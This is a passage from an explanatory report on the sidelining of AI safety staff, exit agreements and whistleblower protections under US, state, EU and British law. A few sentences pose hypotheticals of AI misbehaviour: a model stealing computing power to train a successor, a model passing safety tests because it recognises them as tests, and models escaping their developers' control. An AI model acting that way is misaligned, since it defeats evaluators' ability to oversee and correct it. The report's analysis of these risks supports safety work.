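| Mission Alignment | Promoting the company's mission of benefiting all of humanity | Disbanded by February 2026 | Seven staff moved to other teams |
| Preparedness | Assessing catastrophic risks and designing safeguards | Reportedly disbanded in July 2026, which OpenAI denies | Separate leaders handle each kind of risk |

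Of these, only the preparedness team clearly enforced safety rules, since it did the assessments that OpenAI's safety framework depends on. Closing a research or advisory team can still make the company less safe, but it doesn't remove anyone who could delay a release.

The best evidence that OpenAI deprived a team of resources concerns Superalignment. In July 2023, OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. This was less generous than it sounded because the amount was fixed. If OpenAI's computing power tripled every year, the promised amount would have fallen below 1% of the total by July 2026.

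OpenAI often refused requests for even a fraction of the promised compute, a member of the team told TechCrunch. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that his staff had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do.

OpenAI has not published how it allocated its machines. A shortage alone would prove little, since every research team there probably wanted more than it got. But OpenAI had made this team a specific promise, two insiders described a shortage, and the chief executive did not dispute Leike's account when he replied. OpenAI probably broke the promise, though this doesn't show that it was punishing the team.

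There is less evidence of sidelining in the next two cases. Miles Brundage, who led AGI Readiness, said he was leaving to work independently and publish more freely. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became the company's "chief futurist". A new title without a team can be a polite form of sidelining, and Achiam had left OpenAI by August. But his team's job was to promote the mission, so closing it probably did little to weaken enforcement.

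In July 2026 Johannes Heidecke left after two years as OpenAI's head of safety systems, and Saachi Jain replaced him, at first temporarily. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* describes a memo in which Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, the vice-president of research and safety. Chen wrote that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. Critics replied that a safety team inside the research organisation has less power to delay a product.

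Later events partly support Chen's argument. In September OpenAI proposed giving the head of safety a veto over its largest training runs, and it scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did badly in safety tests. A company trying to sideline its safety staff would be unlikely to do either. But both decisions followed the Hugging Face breach, and the reporting line may matter more once outside attention fades. Jain was also the third person to run safety systems since 2024. Under Hollander's theory, each new head has to earn credit with colleagues before making unpopular decisions.

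The dispute over the preparedness team is partly about the word "disbanded". The Financial Times dated the closure to a few weeks after the breach. TNW repeated the story without first asking OpenAI for comment, then added the company's denial. In both accounts, different senior people now lead the work on biological and cyber risks. Nobody appears to have lost a job. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run the team for about five months, moved to studying the implications of self-improving AI.

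Outsiders don't know whether anyone still assesses the risks together. Suppose a model falls just short of the danger levels for both hacking and improving itself. Two specialists working separately might each approve it, but someone who saw both results might worry that the model could steal computing power and use it to train a better version of itself. OpenAI says all the specialists report to Jain, so she could combine their findings. Whether she has the staff and time to do this would be better evidence about sidelining than whether the team still formally exists.

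### What a resignation shows

People often treat a safety researcher's resignation as a judgment on the company. Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* that when Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, his resignation posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. He had spent three years researching AI model training, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly.

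On 5 October he testified voluntarily to New York City Council that, on the current path, humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI. The Associated Press's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reports that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta told the same hearing they were focused on safety.

Coxon did not enforce safety rules, and he complained that the companies were racing each other, not that anyone had punished him. His resignation is evidence of what one well-informed insider believes about the danger of AI, but we can learn very little from it about retaliation.

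Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, notes that two people who lead safety teams at Anthropic publicly agreed with parts of Coxon's posts. Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and Samuel Marks wrote that AI developers keep building partly because of commercial pressure. They presumably did not expect to lose their jobs for this. However, both are senior, and like the signers of the July letter, they accused no particular colleague.

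Recent protest resignations at Google DeepMind have concerned military work. Alex Turner, a research scientist, campaigned for months against a Pentagon contract and sent the chief executive, Demis Hassabis, 25 pages of proposed contract terms and oversight measures. In *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*, Stan (2026) reports Turner's claim that Google signed the deal while senior policy staff were still reviewing his proposals. In his July essay, *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner warns readers that they can't verify his descriptions of private conversations and should weigh them accordingly.

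Turner had no authority over contracts, so if his account is right, Google ignored a critic rather than sidelining an enforcer. But Google may have sidelined its policy staff, if its own procedure required it to wait for their review. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind, also resigned in October over military contracts.

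Most people who leave AI companies have more ordinary reasons. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer left Google DeepMind for OpenAI, and two days later the Nobel laureate John Jumper said he was leaving for Anthropic. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) describes a talent war. David Silver left DeepMind to found his own company. Business Insider counted twelve executives who had left OpenAI by August, including the heads of revenue and applications. Showing that safety staff are leaving unusually fast would require comparing them with other researchers of similar seniority.

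People can also resign for more than one reason. Leike joined Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, within weeks of resigning. He may have left partly because another company offered him the computing power and staff he wanted, which would not make his criticism false.

Whether someone resigns depends on their alternatives as well as on how the company treats them. Suppose a company excludes two testers from release decisions because they objected to a launch. One has a good offer from a competitor, so they resign and explain why. The other stays and says nothing, because leaving before a stock market listing would mean forfeiting $3 million in unvested shares. Someone counting resignations would find only one of the two cases of sidelining.

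The people who stay seldom speak publicly. Some are afraid, some are waiting for their shares, and others think the company treats them well and see no reason to post about it. Public resignations therefore can't show how common any of these experiences is.

People who give up something valuable to speak when they resign are more convincing because they are more likely to believe what they say, although they may still be wrong. The clearest example also showed why so many earlier departures had been quiet.

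### Vested equity in exchange for silence

Daniel Kokotajlo spent two years on OpenAI's governance and safety teams and resigned in April 2024. OpenAI asked him to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which would have forbidden him to criticise the company. He refused, although he expected to lose vested equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets valued the equity at $1.7–2 million, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, an organisation that helps AI whistleblowers.

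The tester in the first section's example kept 1,800 vested shares, worth $360,000, when she left. An ordinary severance agreement might offer her an extra $50,000 not to criticise the company, and she would be no worse off if she refused. Under OpenAI's terms, an employee who left and refused to sign risked losing her vested shares.

The agreement also barred people from revealing that it existed. New recruits could not learn about it from former employees, and departing employees had to decide whether to sign without knowing if anyone else had refused. The practice appears to date from 2017, and more than 500 people may have signed.

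Departing employees' silence made it harder to interpret why they left. If contented and alarmed employees both have to keep quiet, outsiders can learn nothing from their silence. William Saunders left the Superalignment team in February 2024 and answered "no comment" when asked why. That September he told the US Senate that AI companies were racing ahead without knowing how to make advanced AI safe.

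Kokotajlo confirmed in an online comment on 11 May 2024 that he had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. Six days later, Vox published Kelsey Piper's investigation of the agreements. OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours, and the next day Altman wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. That may be true, but a company doesn't need to carry out a threat to take back equity if almost everyone signs.

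Altman apologised and said he had not known that the documents let OpenAI take back equity. Vox then reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had signed off on those provisions. He may not have read every clause, but in that case he failed to notice that he was approving a serious restriction on every employee who left.

OpenAI removed the non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers. It also promised to release former employees from existing non-disparagement terms unless the obligation was mutual. By AIWI's count, five people have said publicly that OpenAI released them from these terms. Anthropic had used similar terms in severance agreements. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in July 2024 that the company had been removing them since June and would not enforce the old ones.

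Confidentiality agreements remain, and they forbid people to reveal secrets. A non-disparagement agreement can forbid even an opinion based on public facts. Leike's remark about shiny products disclosed no secret, but it would have broken a promise not to disparage the company. A tester explaining which test a team skipped will probably still need to reveal something confidential.

Other companies have been less clear about their terms. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, rates AI companies on whether their contracts could stop staff from reporting safety problems. In the January 2026 ratings, Anthropic scored 10 out of 10, OpenAI and Google scored 7, and Meta and xAI scored zero because they had disclosed no protection for staff who make such reports. The scores reflect what companies have published, so a zero does not prove that a company silences its staff.

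Whistleblowers from OpenAI also took the agreements to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, in July 2024. Their complaint alleged that the terms illegally discouraged staff from warning regulators. According to The Washington Post, the complaint said that employees had to give up whistleblower rewards and get the company's consent before disclosing information to the authorities. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected the right to make legally protected disclosures, and that it had already changed its exit paperwork.

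Five senators wrote to Altman about the agreements that month. The SEC has not announced any action, but it normally keeps investigations confidential and can drop them without an announcement, so its silence doesn't show whether the agreements were legal. In October 2024, OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns, which prohibits retaliation and tells employees that they may report to government agencies. AIWI questions whether the policy is legally binding and whether the people who investigate complaints are independent enough of the company's executives.

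### The "Right to Warn" letter

After the Vox investigation, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies for broader promises. Their open letter, published on 4 June 2024, argued that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal acts, while many dangers of AI are still legal. VentureBeat printed the full text, which asks companies to commit to four principles:

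1. The company will not make or enforce agreements against criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested pay.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism and let staff raise concerns with those bodies or the public, provided that they protect trade secrets.
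4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth principle caused the most disagreement. Joshua Achiam, then a researcher at OpenAI, supported some protection for whistleblowers but called the letter a serious mistake. He argued on X that even well-meant leaks of confidential information from leading AI companies could be dangerous. In his view, the letter would in effect let safety staff disclose whatever they personally thought right. He also warned that product teams would stop inviting safety staff to sensitive meetings if they feared someone might later publicise what was said.

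The signatories' best reply is in their letter. They accept that people should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and, once an adequate anonymous reporting process exists, should use it first. Until then, they argue, employees should remain free to go to the public. A company worried about leaks can therefore make them less likely by setting up a process that staff trust.

This answers much of Achiam's first objection. But the letter doesn't specify who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed. If the employee decides, a tester who loses an argument could conclude that the process failed and publish details that help others build a dangerous model. If the company decides, the principle protects almost nobody. An outside body could decide, but the letter doesn't propose one for this purpose.

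In his warning about meetings, Achiam in effect predicted sidelining. A product manager who excludes a tester because he fears a leak may not mean to punish her, but she still loses access. The signatories could reply that staff who trust an internal process have less reason to go public. The manager would still have to believe that, and a leak by one tester could make him suspicious of them all.

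The principles would also not have settled OpenAI's dispute with Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The third principle covers concerns raised with an independent organisation such as METR, but only if the employee protects trade secrets. The two sides disagree about whether the researchers mishandled sensitive information.

In response to the letter, OpenAI agreed that rigorous debate was crucial and pointed to an anonymous hotline for staff and a new safety committee. The hotline would meet part of the letter's second principle, which also includes a route to regulators and an independent organisation. Google did not comment.

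The signatories who gave their names have mostly done well since. Kokotajlo runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Jacob Hilton heads the Alignment Research Center, Saunders and Daniel Ziegler work at Anthropic, and Neel Nanda still leads a research team at Google DeepMind. But all four signatories who worked at OpenAI when they signed stayed anonymous, and nothing public shows what happened to them.

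## Legal protection for people whose job is to report

Legislators wrote most anti-retaliation laws to protect people who discover a crime and tell the authorities. An evaluator at an AI company usually tells her own manager, as part of her job, about a danger that may not be illegal. Whether the law protects her depends on who receives the report, whether the danger is illegal, and whether reporting it was one of her duties.

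### The job-duty exclusion

A job-duty exclusion is a legal rule that leaves a report unprotected because making it was part of the employee's job. The best-known version comes from *Garcetti v. Ceballos*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2006. A defence lawyer told Richard Ceballos, a Los Angeles prosecutor, that the sworn statement behind a search warrant was inaccurate. Ceballos checked, agreed, and wrote a memo advising his superiors to drop the case, but they went ahead with it. He said they then reassigned him, moved him to another courthouse and denied him a promotion.

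The Court ruled five to four against Ceballos, who had written the memo because his job required it. It held that public employees who speak as part of their official duties are not speaking as citizens, so the First Amendment does not protect them from discipline for what they say.

The First Amendment restrains only the government, so this ruling does not directly affect staff at OpenAI or Anthropic. It does apply to people who test AI models for the US government, although federal statutes protect them separately. Some courts have used similar reasoning, known as the "manager rule", in cases against private employers. Under this rule, the law protects an employee who handles complaints or compliance only if she steps outside that role and opposes the employer.

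Janet Brush, a loss-prevention manager at Sears, lost her case because of the manager rule. While investigating a sexual harassment complaint, she heard an allegation that a manager had raped the woman who complained. Brush pressed Sears to tell the police. Sears dismissed her, and she sued under Title VII, the job discrimination law. In *Brush v. Sears* (2012), the Eleventh Circuit ruled that she had no claim because a manager who disagrees with the company in the normal course of her work is not engaged in protected activity. The court did not publish the opinion as a precedent, so later judges can follow it but don't have to.

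The Fourth Circuit rejected the manager rule in *DeMasters v. Carilion Clinic* (2015). Neil DeMasters counselled employees of a Virginia hospital group. One employee reported being sexually harassed by a manager, and DeMasters helped him complain. After the employee sued and settled, the company dismissed DeMasters. By his account, managers told him that he had failed to take the employer's side. The judges let his Title VII claim go ahead, reasoning that the rule would strip protection from the personnel, counselling and legal staff best able to help victims of discrimination.

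The argument for the exclusion is that an employer must be able to judge the work it pays for. If an evaluator writes 50 reports a year and the law protects all of them, any dismissal will follow a protected report, and she will always have grounds to sue. The company also gets no warning of a dispute, because her accusation arrives in the same form as her ordinary work. Justice Kennedy, writing for the majority in *Garcetti*, added that whistleblower statutes already protect people who expose wrongdoing, and he cited California's among others.

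Legal protection for a report does not make an evaluator immune from dismissal. She still has to show that the report helped cause her dismissal, and the company can still defend itself by proving that it would have dismissed her anyway for careless work. Courts can use these requirements to reject weak claims. Excluding reports made as part of the job also blocks strong claims, even if the manager wrote in an email that he was dismissing her for the report.

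The exclusion also gives employees a reason to report outside their organization first, as Justice Stevens objected in his *Garcetti* dissent. A prosecutor who wrote to a newspaper about the warrant might have had more protection than Ceballos had for telling his boss. This is a bad incentive for an AI company that worries about leaks. The argument against the exclusion seems stronger here, particularly since the people with testing duties may be the only ones who know that someone skipped a test.

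In 2012, Congress passed a compromise for federal civil servants. The law protects reports they make in the normal course of their duties, but an employee whose main job is to investigate and disclose wrongdoing must prove that the manager acted in reprisal, which is a heavier burden than other civil servants face.

### Internal reports under the securities laws

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Trevor Murray and Eileen Foster both used, covers reports to a supervisor. In a 2010 case about an internal auditor at Morgan Stanley, the Labor Department's review board decided that it also covers reports that are part of the employee's job. An AI evaluator would have difficulty using this law because her report has to concern fraud or a breach of securities rules.

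Securities law may offer a way round this. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) describes the theory behind the complaint that OpenAI staff sent to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 2024. If a company tells investors that it keeps certain safety promises and then breaks them, it may have misled those investors. Wilson and colleagues point out that this theory would not protect staff who reported that their company had built something dangerous if the company had made no promises.

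The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offers better remedies, including double back pay and the right to sue directly in federal court. Paul Somers sued under it after Digital Realty, a data-centre company, dismissed him. He had reported suspected securities violations to senior management but not to the SEC. In *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court unanimously held that Dodd-Frank's ban on retaliation protects only people who have reported to the SEC. Somers could have relied on Sarbanes-Oxley, but he had not filed the required complaint within 180 days.

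An employee who loses her job after reporting a problem only to her manager has no Dodd-Frank claim, and writing to the SEC afterward would be too late. A careful lawyer would advise her to write to the SEC before telling her manager. Companies that want to hear about problems early therefore also have reason to dislike this result.

The SEC also pays rewards for information. By mid-2025 it had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 whistleblowers (Bullock and Arnold, 2025, *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*). But it generally doesn't reward employees whose main duties are compliance or internal audit for what they learn in those jobs. This stops them from saving up violations to report for money instead of getting them fixed. There are exceptions, such as when 120 days have passed since the employee reported the information to her supervisor or the chief compliance officer. The rule limits only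 rewards, so a compliance officer who reports to the SEC can still sue over retaliation.

### California

Most leading American AI companies are headquartered in California, which rejected the job-duty exclusion by statute. Labor Code section 1102.5, the state's general whistleblower law, covers a report to a superior "regardless of whether disclosing the information is part of the employee's job duties" (text from FindLaw). A law firm's guide, *Labor Code § 1102.5, California’s Whistleblower Retaliation Law*, dates this clause to January 2014. *This is not a race*, in Advocate Magazine, notes that numerous California courts had protected such reports even before then.

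The law also protects employees who report unlawful conduct to someone who already knows about it. Faegre Drinker's *California Supreme Court* summarises a case against a company called Kolla's in which the court protected an employee who had made such a report. This matters to evaluators because the manager who receives a report about a skipped test may be the person who decided to skip it.

But section 1102.5 protects only reports of legal violations. In June 2025, Bullock and Arnold illustrated this gap with a hypothetical case. A routine test shows that a new model can carry out devastating cyberattacks once someone gets around its safeguards. The company releases it anyway, with weak protections, and misdescribes the test results. An employee tells a government agency and loses her job. At the time, it was unclear whether the company would have broken any law, and therefore whether she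 could sue.

California closed part of this gap with *SB 53*, which took effect in January 2026. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) had recommended whistleblower protections to the governor. The law protects a "covered employee", defined as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, injury from a loss of control over a model, and certain thefts of model weights.

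SB 53's definition protects an evaluator because safety is her job, which is the same reason she loses protection under the manager rule. A court could hardly read a job-duty exclusion into a law that covers only people with safety duties.

The definition leaves out everyone else, such as an engineer who trains models and sees that a colleague skipped a test. An earlier draft of the bill would have covered any employee, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The narrower wording also gives companies a reason to leave risk assessment out of job descriptions. If a company describes a researcher's duties as "measuring model performance", it could argue that she was never responsible for assessing a risk, even if half of her measurements concerned biological weapons.

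A covered employee can qualify for protection in one of two ways, the first of which is to have reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk from the company's activities poses a "specific and substantial danger" to the public. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, escaping its developer's or user's control, or committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A chatbot that encouraged self-harm among many separate users would probably not meet this definition.

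Alternatively, she may believe that the company has violated the state's rules for frontier developers, the companies that train the models requiring the most computation. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in the AGORA database of AI laws, requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to write, publish and "comply with" a safety framework, so skipping a test that the framework requires can break state law. This basis for a report may be more useful because the employee doesn't have to show that the model is dangerous.

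This duty also makes section 1102.5 more useful. The engineer who trains models is not a covered employee under SB 53, but she can report a breach of the framework as a violation of a state statute. SB 53 may therefore help more people through its ordinary compliance rules than through its whistleblower section.

The value of this protection depends on what the company wrote in its framework. If the framework promises "appropriate" testing, an employee will struggle to identify a breach. The company can also rewrite the framework, and it has 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it. An employee who reports a breach of the old version during those 30 days might be wrong about the current rules, but she could still have had reasonable cause for her belief.

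SB 53 protects reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, anyone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with power to investigate or correct the problem. The list omits newspapers, outside evaluators such as METR, and the state's Office of Emergency Services, even though that office receives reports of critical safety incidents from companies and the public. An employee who wrote to the office might have to rely on section 1102.5 for protection.

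Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. Anyone who files a report gets monthly updates on the investigation. Every quarter, officers and directors see the reports and the company's responses, except for reports in which they are accused of wrongdoing. But anonymity may be hard to preserve. If only three people knew that a team had skipped a test, the manager can probably guess who reported it.

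An employee who sues faces the same burden of proof as under Sarbanes-Oxley. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her legal fees. She can also ask for a temporary order before trial, such as one giving her job back. The court must consider both the harm to her and the "chilling effect" on other covered employees when deciding whether to grant the order.

California's fines for violating a framework do not apply to retaliation, so enforcement of the whistleblower section will depend largely on whether employees sue. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish a yearly summary of covered employees' reports, with names removed. The summary won't include reports that stayed inside a company, so it can't give outsiders the base rate of retaliation they need.

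### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. An earlier version had a section protecting employees and contractors who reported safety concerns, but the final law does not. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) attributes the deletion to amendments signed in March 2026, while MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* places it in an earlier round of changes.

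The loss is smaller than it looks, because New York's general whistleblower law may suit an AI evaluator better than SB 53 does. It forbids retaliation against an employee for reporting, "whether or not within the scope of the employee's job duties", according to the text published by the New York State Senate. A report to a supervisor counts, and it can concern either an illegal practice or, as Wilson and colleagues explain, a serious and specific risk to public health or safety. The state broadened this law in January 2022, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *New York Expands Whistleblower Protections* (2022).

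New York law therefore protects the evaluator even if she reports internally, reporting is her job, and the danger is neither illegal nor a threat to 50 people. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, so she will be able to report a breach of a framework as a breach of law. The main limitation of New York's protection is that most evaluators at the leading companies work elsewhere.

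The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) copies much of California's approach, including the definition of a covered employee, the two grounds for a report and the kind of anonymous channel. It also protects reports to the state's emergency management agency. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the whistleblower duties begin on 1 January 2027, a year before companies must comply with a published framework. During 2027, skipping a test that the framework requires will not by itself violate the Illinois act.

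The whistleblower section of SB 315 is weak when read alone. The act creates no right for private individuals to sue over violations, and its list of fines does not mention retaliation. It also appears to contain a drafting error. It exempts employees' reports under "Section 30" from public-records requests, but the whistleblower rules are in section 20. A court might correct this, but employees can't be sure that it would.

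The final pages of the act give her more protection by amending Illinois's general Whistleblower Act to forbid retaliation for reporting a violation of SB 315. Employees can sue under the Whistleblower Act. Since January 2025 it has also covered reports to any supervisor, officer or board member about a "substantial and specific danger" to employees or the public, even if the danger is legal. It requires only a good-faith belief, so an evaluator who was sincerely but unreasonably wrong could still be protected. Unlike New York's law, it does not expressly include reports that are part of the job, so a company could try to argue that those reports are excluded.

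### The European Union and Britain

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 has applied to reports of infringements of the AI Act. The directive covers employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants who had reasonable grounds to believe their information was true. They can report inside the company or to an authority. In some circumstances they can go public, for instance if an authority failed to take appropriate action in time on an earlier report, or if the danger is imminent.

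Under the EU Whistleblower Directive, a report must concern a breach of EU rules, but a breach includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without being strictly unlawful. The AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to test them and reduce serious risks, so an evaluator could argue that replacing a meaningful test with an easy one defeats the purpose of that duty. It is uncertain whether a court would agree because these rules are so new.

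Under the directive, retaliation includes demotion, changed duties and negative performance reviews. Once an employee shows that she made a report and suffered harm, the employer has to prove it acted for other, justified reasons. Contracts cannot waive these rights. These rules would help someone whose company sidelined her without giving a reason.

The directive has no general job-duty exclusion, but member states carry it out through their own laws. Ireland, where several American technology companies have their European headquarters, excludes matters that the worker or employer is responsible for detecting or investigating. The exclusion does not apply when the employer itself did wrong, so it should not affect an evaluator who reports her own company. An evaluator in San Francisco probably couldn't rely on any of these European laws just because her company sells its model in Europe.

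Google DeepMind's London staff come under British law. The Public Interest Disclosure Act of 1998 covers a worker who tells her employer that someone's health or safety is likely to be in danger, if she reasonably believes this and thinks the report is in the public interest. The danger does not have to be illegal, and the act does not exclude people whose job is to report.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

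No U.S. federal law deals specifically with AI whistleblowers. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) would create one. Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in the Senate in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. Bullock and Arnold explain that the bill would protect reports of a company's failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company broke no law. It would also cover reports of weak security that could let someone steal a model's weights or the secrets behind its algorithms.

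Under the bill, the employee could report to her boss, the Justice Department or Congress, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792* (2026). If her employer retaliated, she would first complain to the Labor Department and could go to federal court if it did not act, according to congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The remedies include getting her job back and double back pay. The bill appears to take its burden of proof from the aviation whistleblower law, which uses the same contributing-factor test as Sarbanes-Oxley.

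The bill would also stop employers from using any contract or condition of employment to waive these rights. Bullock and Arnold consider this important because even an unenforceable agreement can frighten an employee who can't afford to defend a lawsuit. The wording would probably also defeat a clause that sends retaliation claims to private arbitration.

S. 1792 does not appear to mention job duties. Courts might read it the way the Labor Department reads Sarbanes-Oxley, but explicit protection for reports made as part of the job would be safer. Congress included this in money laundering law in 2020, when it protected reports to an employer "including as part of the job duties" of the person reporting. Adding those words to the bill would remove the risk that a judge follows *Brush*.

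The AI Whistleblower Protection Act probably won't become law in this Congress. PolicySoup's tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, still lists the bill in the Senate committee that received it on the day it was introduced. Twenty-two groups sent that committee's chairman a letter supporting it, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from the Office of Senator Chuck Grassley. If lawmakers don't pass the bill, alone or as part of another bill, before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

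Congress could also leave whistleblowers worse off by pre-empting state laws, or overriding them with a federal law. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In March 2026, however, the White House was again urging Congress to pre-empt state AI laws, as Cooley reported. A lawmaker can support both pre-emption and whistleblower protection. Representative Jay Obernolte, who led the 2025 effort to pre-empt state laws, also co-sponsored the House version of Grassley's bill.

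Depending on its wording, a federal law that cancelled only state AI rules might leave section 1102.5 in place, since that section applies to every industry. But the federal law would remove the duty to comply with a safety framework, so a skipped test might no longer violate any state law. An evaluator in California who reported the skipped test could then lose protection under section 1102.5, even though its text had not changed.

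### Objections from both sides

Companies' most serious concern is trade secrets. An angry employee could copy a valuable training method, describe it as evidence of danger, and claim whistleblower protection. Wilson and colleagues reply that an employee can often report a test result without revealing how the model works. If she needs to include a secret to report a suspected violation of law, federal trade-secret law already lets her give it in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but not to a competitor or a journalist.

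This answer works well for reports to the government, though agencies can leak too. It works even better for internal reports, because the company already knows its own secrets. The dispute over Tomek Korbak and METR concerned an outside evaluator, and neither SB 53 nor S. 1792 appears to protect reports to outside evaluators.

As of June 2025, industry had offered little public opposition to Grassley's bill. Bullock and Arnold argued that month that whistleblower protections put little burden on companies, which only have to refrain from retaliating. This slightly understates the burden, because a company that wants to dismiss an evaluator who performs poorly but has filed reports will have to keep better records and may have to defend a lawsuit. Companies in aviation and finance already bear this burden.

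Other critics find the laws too weak. Bullock and Arnold acknowledge that S. 1792 would probably not protect reports of "highly speculative future harms". Whether AI evaluators are protected could therefore depend on what judges consider too speculative. Suppose an evaluator suspects that a model passed its safety tests only because it recognised that they were tests. Her company hired her to find this sort of problem, but a judge might call her concern speculative because she can't point to a victim, a date or a particular attack.

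This problem is worse when nobody ran the test that would have shown whether the model posed a specific danger, because the evaluator then lacks the evidence the law requires. A standard based on danger therefore works best when earlier results were already alarming, while a rule that requires the test protects her even if the model later turns out to be harmless.

Procedures can also be too slow. Wilson and colleagues describe the case of John Barnett, a Boeing whistleblower who filed a complaint with the Labor Department under the aviation law. The department's investigation took nearly four years, and the case was still unresolved when he died three years later. S. 1792 would let an employee take a case to federal court if the department took too long, but a lawsuit also takes time. AI companies can release several generations of models before a case ends.

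These laws also don't easily deal with mild or gradual retaliation. Wilson and colleagues quote an anonymous AI employee who expected that using official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. SB 53 forbids retaliation in general terms, so judges must decide whether an evaluator who gets fewer machines or invitations has been harmed enough to sue.

### One evaluator under each law

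Suppose an evaluator at a large AI developer tests a new model for its ability to help make biological weapons. The company's published framework requires six tests before release, but she learns that the research team ran only four. She emails her manager, who already knew, and the head of safety. She contacts nobody outside the company. Five weeks later, the company moves her to writing documentation and cuts her pay by $60,000 a year. Assume that she can prove the email contributed to this decision and the company can't prove that it would have demoted her anyway.

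In a version of this case with one fact changed, the framework leaves the choice of tests to the research team, so no rule required the two tests the team skipped. But the four completed tests gave her good reason to believe that the model could help a terrorist kill thousands of people.

The table gives the likely result under each law, assuming the law is in force and applies where she works. These results are predictions, since courts have not yet ruled on most of these questions.

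| Law | The framework required the tests | No rule required them, but early results were alarming | What decides the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Amendment, under *Garcetti* | No | No | Her employer is private, and even a public one could discipline her for a report that was part of her job. |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Only if she reported suspected fraud | Only if she reported suspected fraud | The employer generally has to be a public company or work for one. |
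| Dodd-Frank | No | No | She did not report to the SEC. |
| California section 1102.5 | Yes | Probably not | She has to report a violation of law. |
| California SB 53 | Yes | Yes | Testing for this danger is her job, and thousands of deaths would far exceed the threshold. |
| New York's general law, from 2027 | Yes | Yes | The law covers serious dangers and reports that are part of the job. |
| Illinois law, during 2027 | Not for the breach alone | Probably | The duty to follow a framework starts in 2028. |
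| EU directive | Probably | Possibly | She has to connect the skipped tests to a duty in the AI Act. |
| British law | Probably | Yes | A likely danger to health is enough. |
| S. 1792, if Congress passed it | Not for the breach alone | Probably | Breaking a framework violates state law, not necessarily federal law. |

If the framework did not require the tests and the first four results were reassuring, she would probably lose under every law in the table. She might still have been right to complain, because four good results don't show what the other two tests would have found.

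The table omits Title VII because her report did not concern discrimination. The manager rule could still affect her if a court used it to interpret a law that does not mention job duties. The wording of section 1102.5 and of New York's law rules this out, and SB 53 makes it very unlikely.

The remedies differ too. If her case took two years, she would lose $120,000 in pay. Under S. 1792 she could recover twice that, $240,000, and get her old job back. SB 53 does not guarantee double back pay, but it lets her ask a judge for a temporary order soon after the demotion. If she wants to return to testing before the company releases its next model, the order could matter more to her than the extra money.

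## Ways to make enforcers harder to punish

Several of the laws in that comparison would protect the evaluator who reported the two missing tests, but only if she sued and won. Few people who bring such claims win, so some industries and governments also try to make enforcers harder to punish in the first place.

### How often lawsuits help

Before suing under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an employee must complain to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US Labor Department agency that investigates retaliation. If she loses, she can ask one of the department's judges to hear the case. *Unfulfilled Expectations* (Moberly, 2007) analysed all the department's decisions from the law's first three years, more than 700. OSHA found for the employee in 13 of 361 cases (3.6%), and the judges in 6 of 93 (6.5%).

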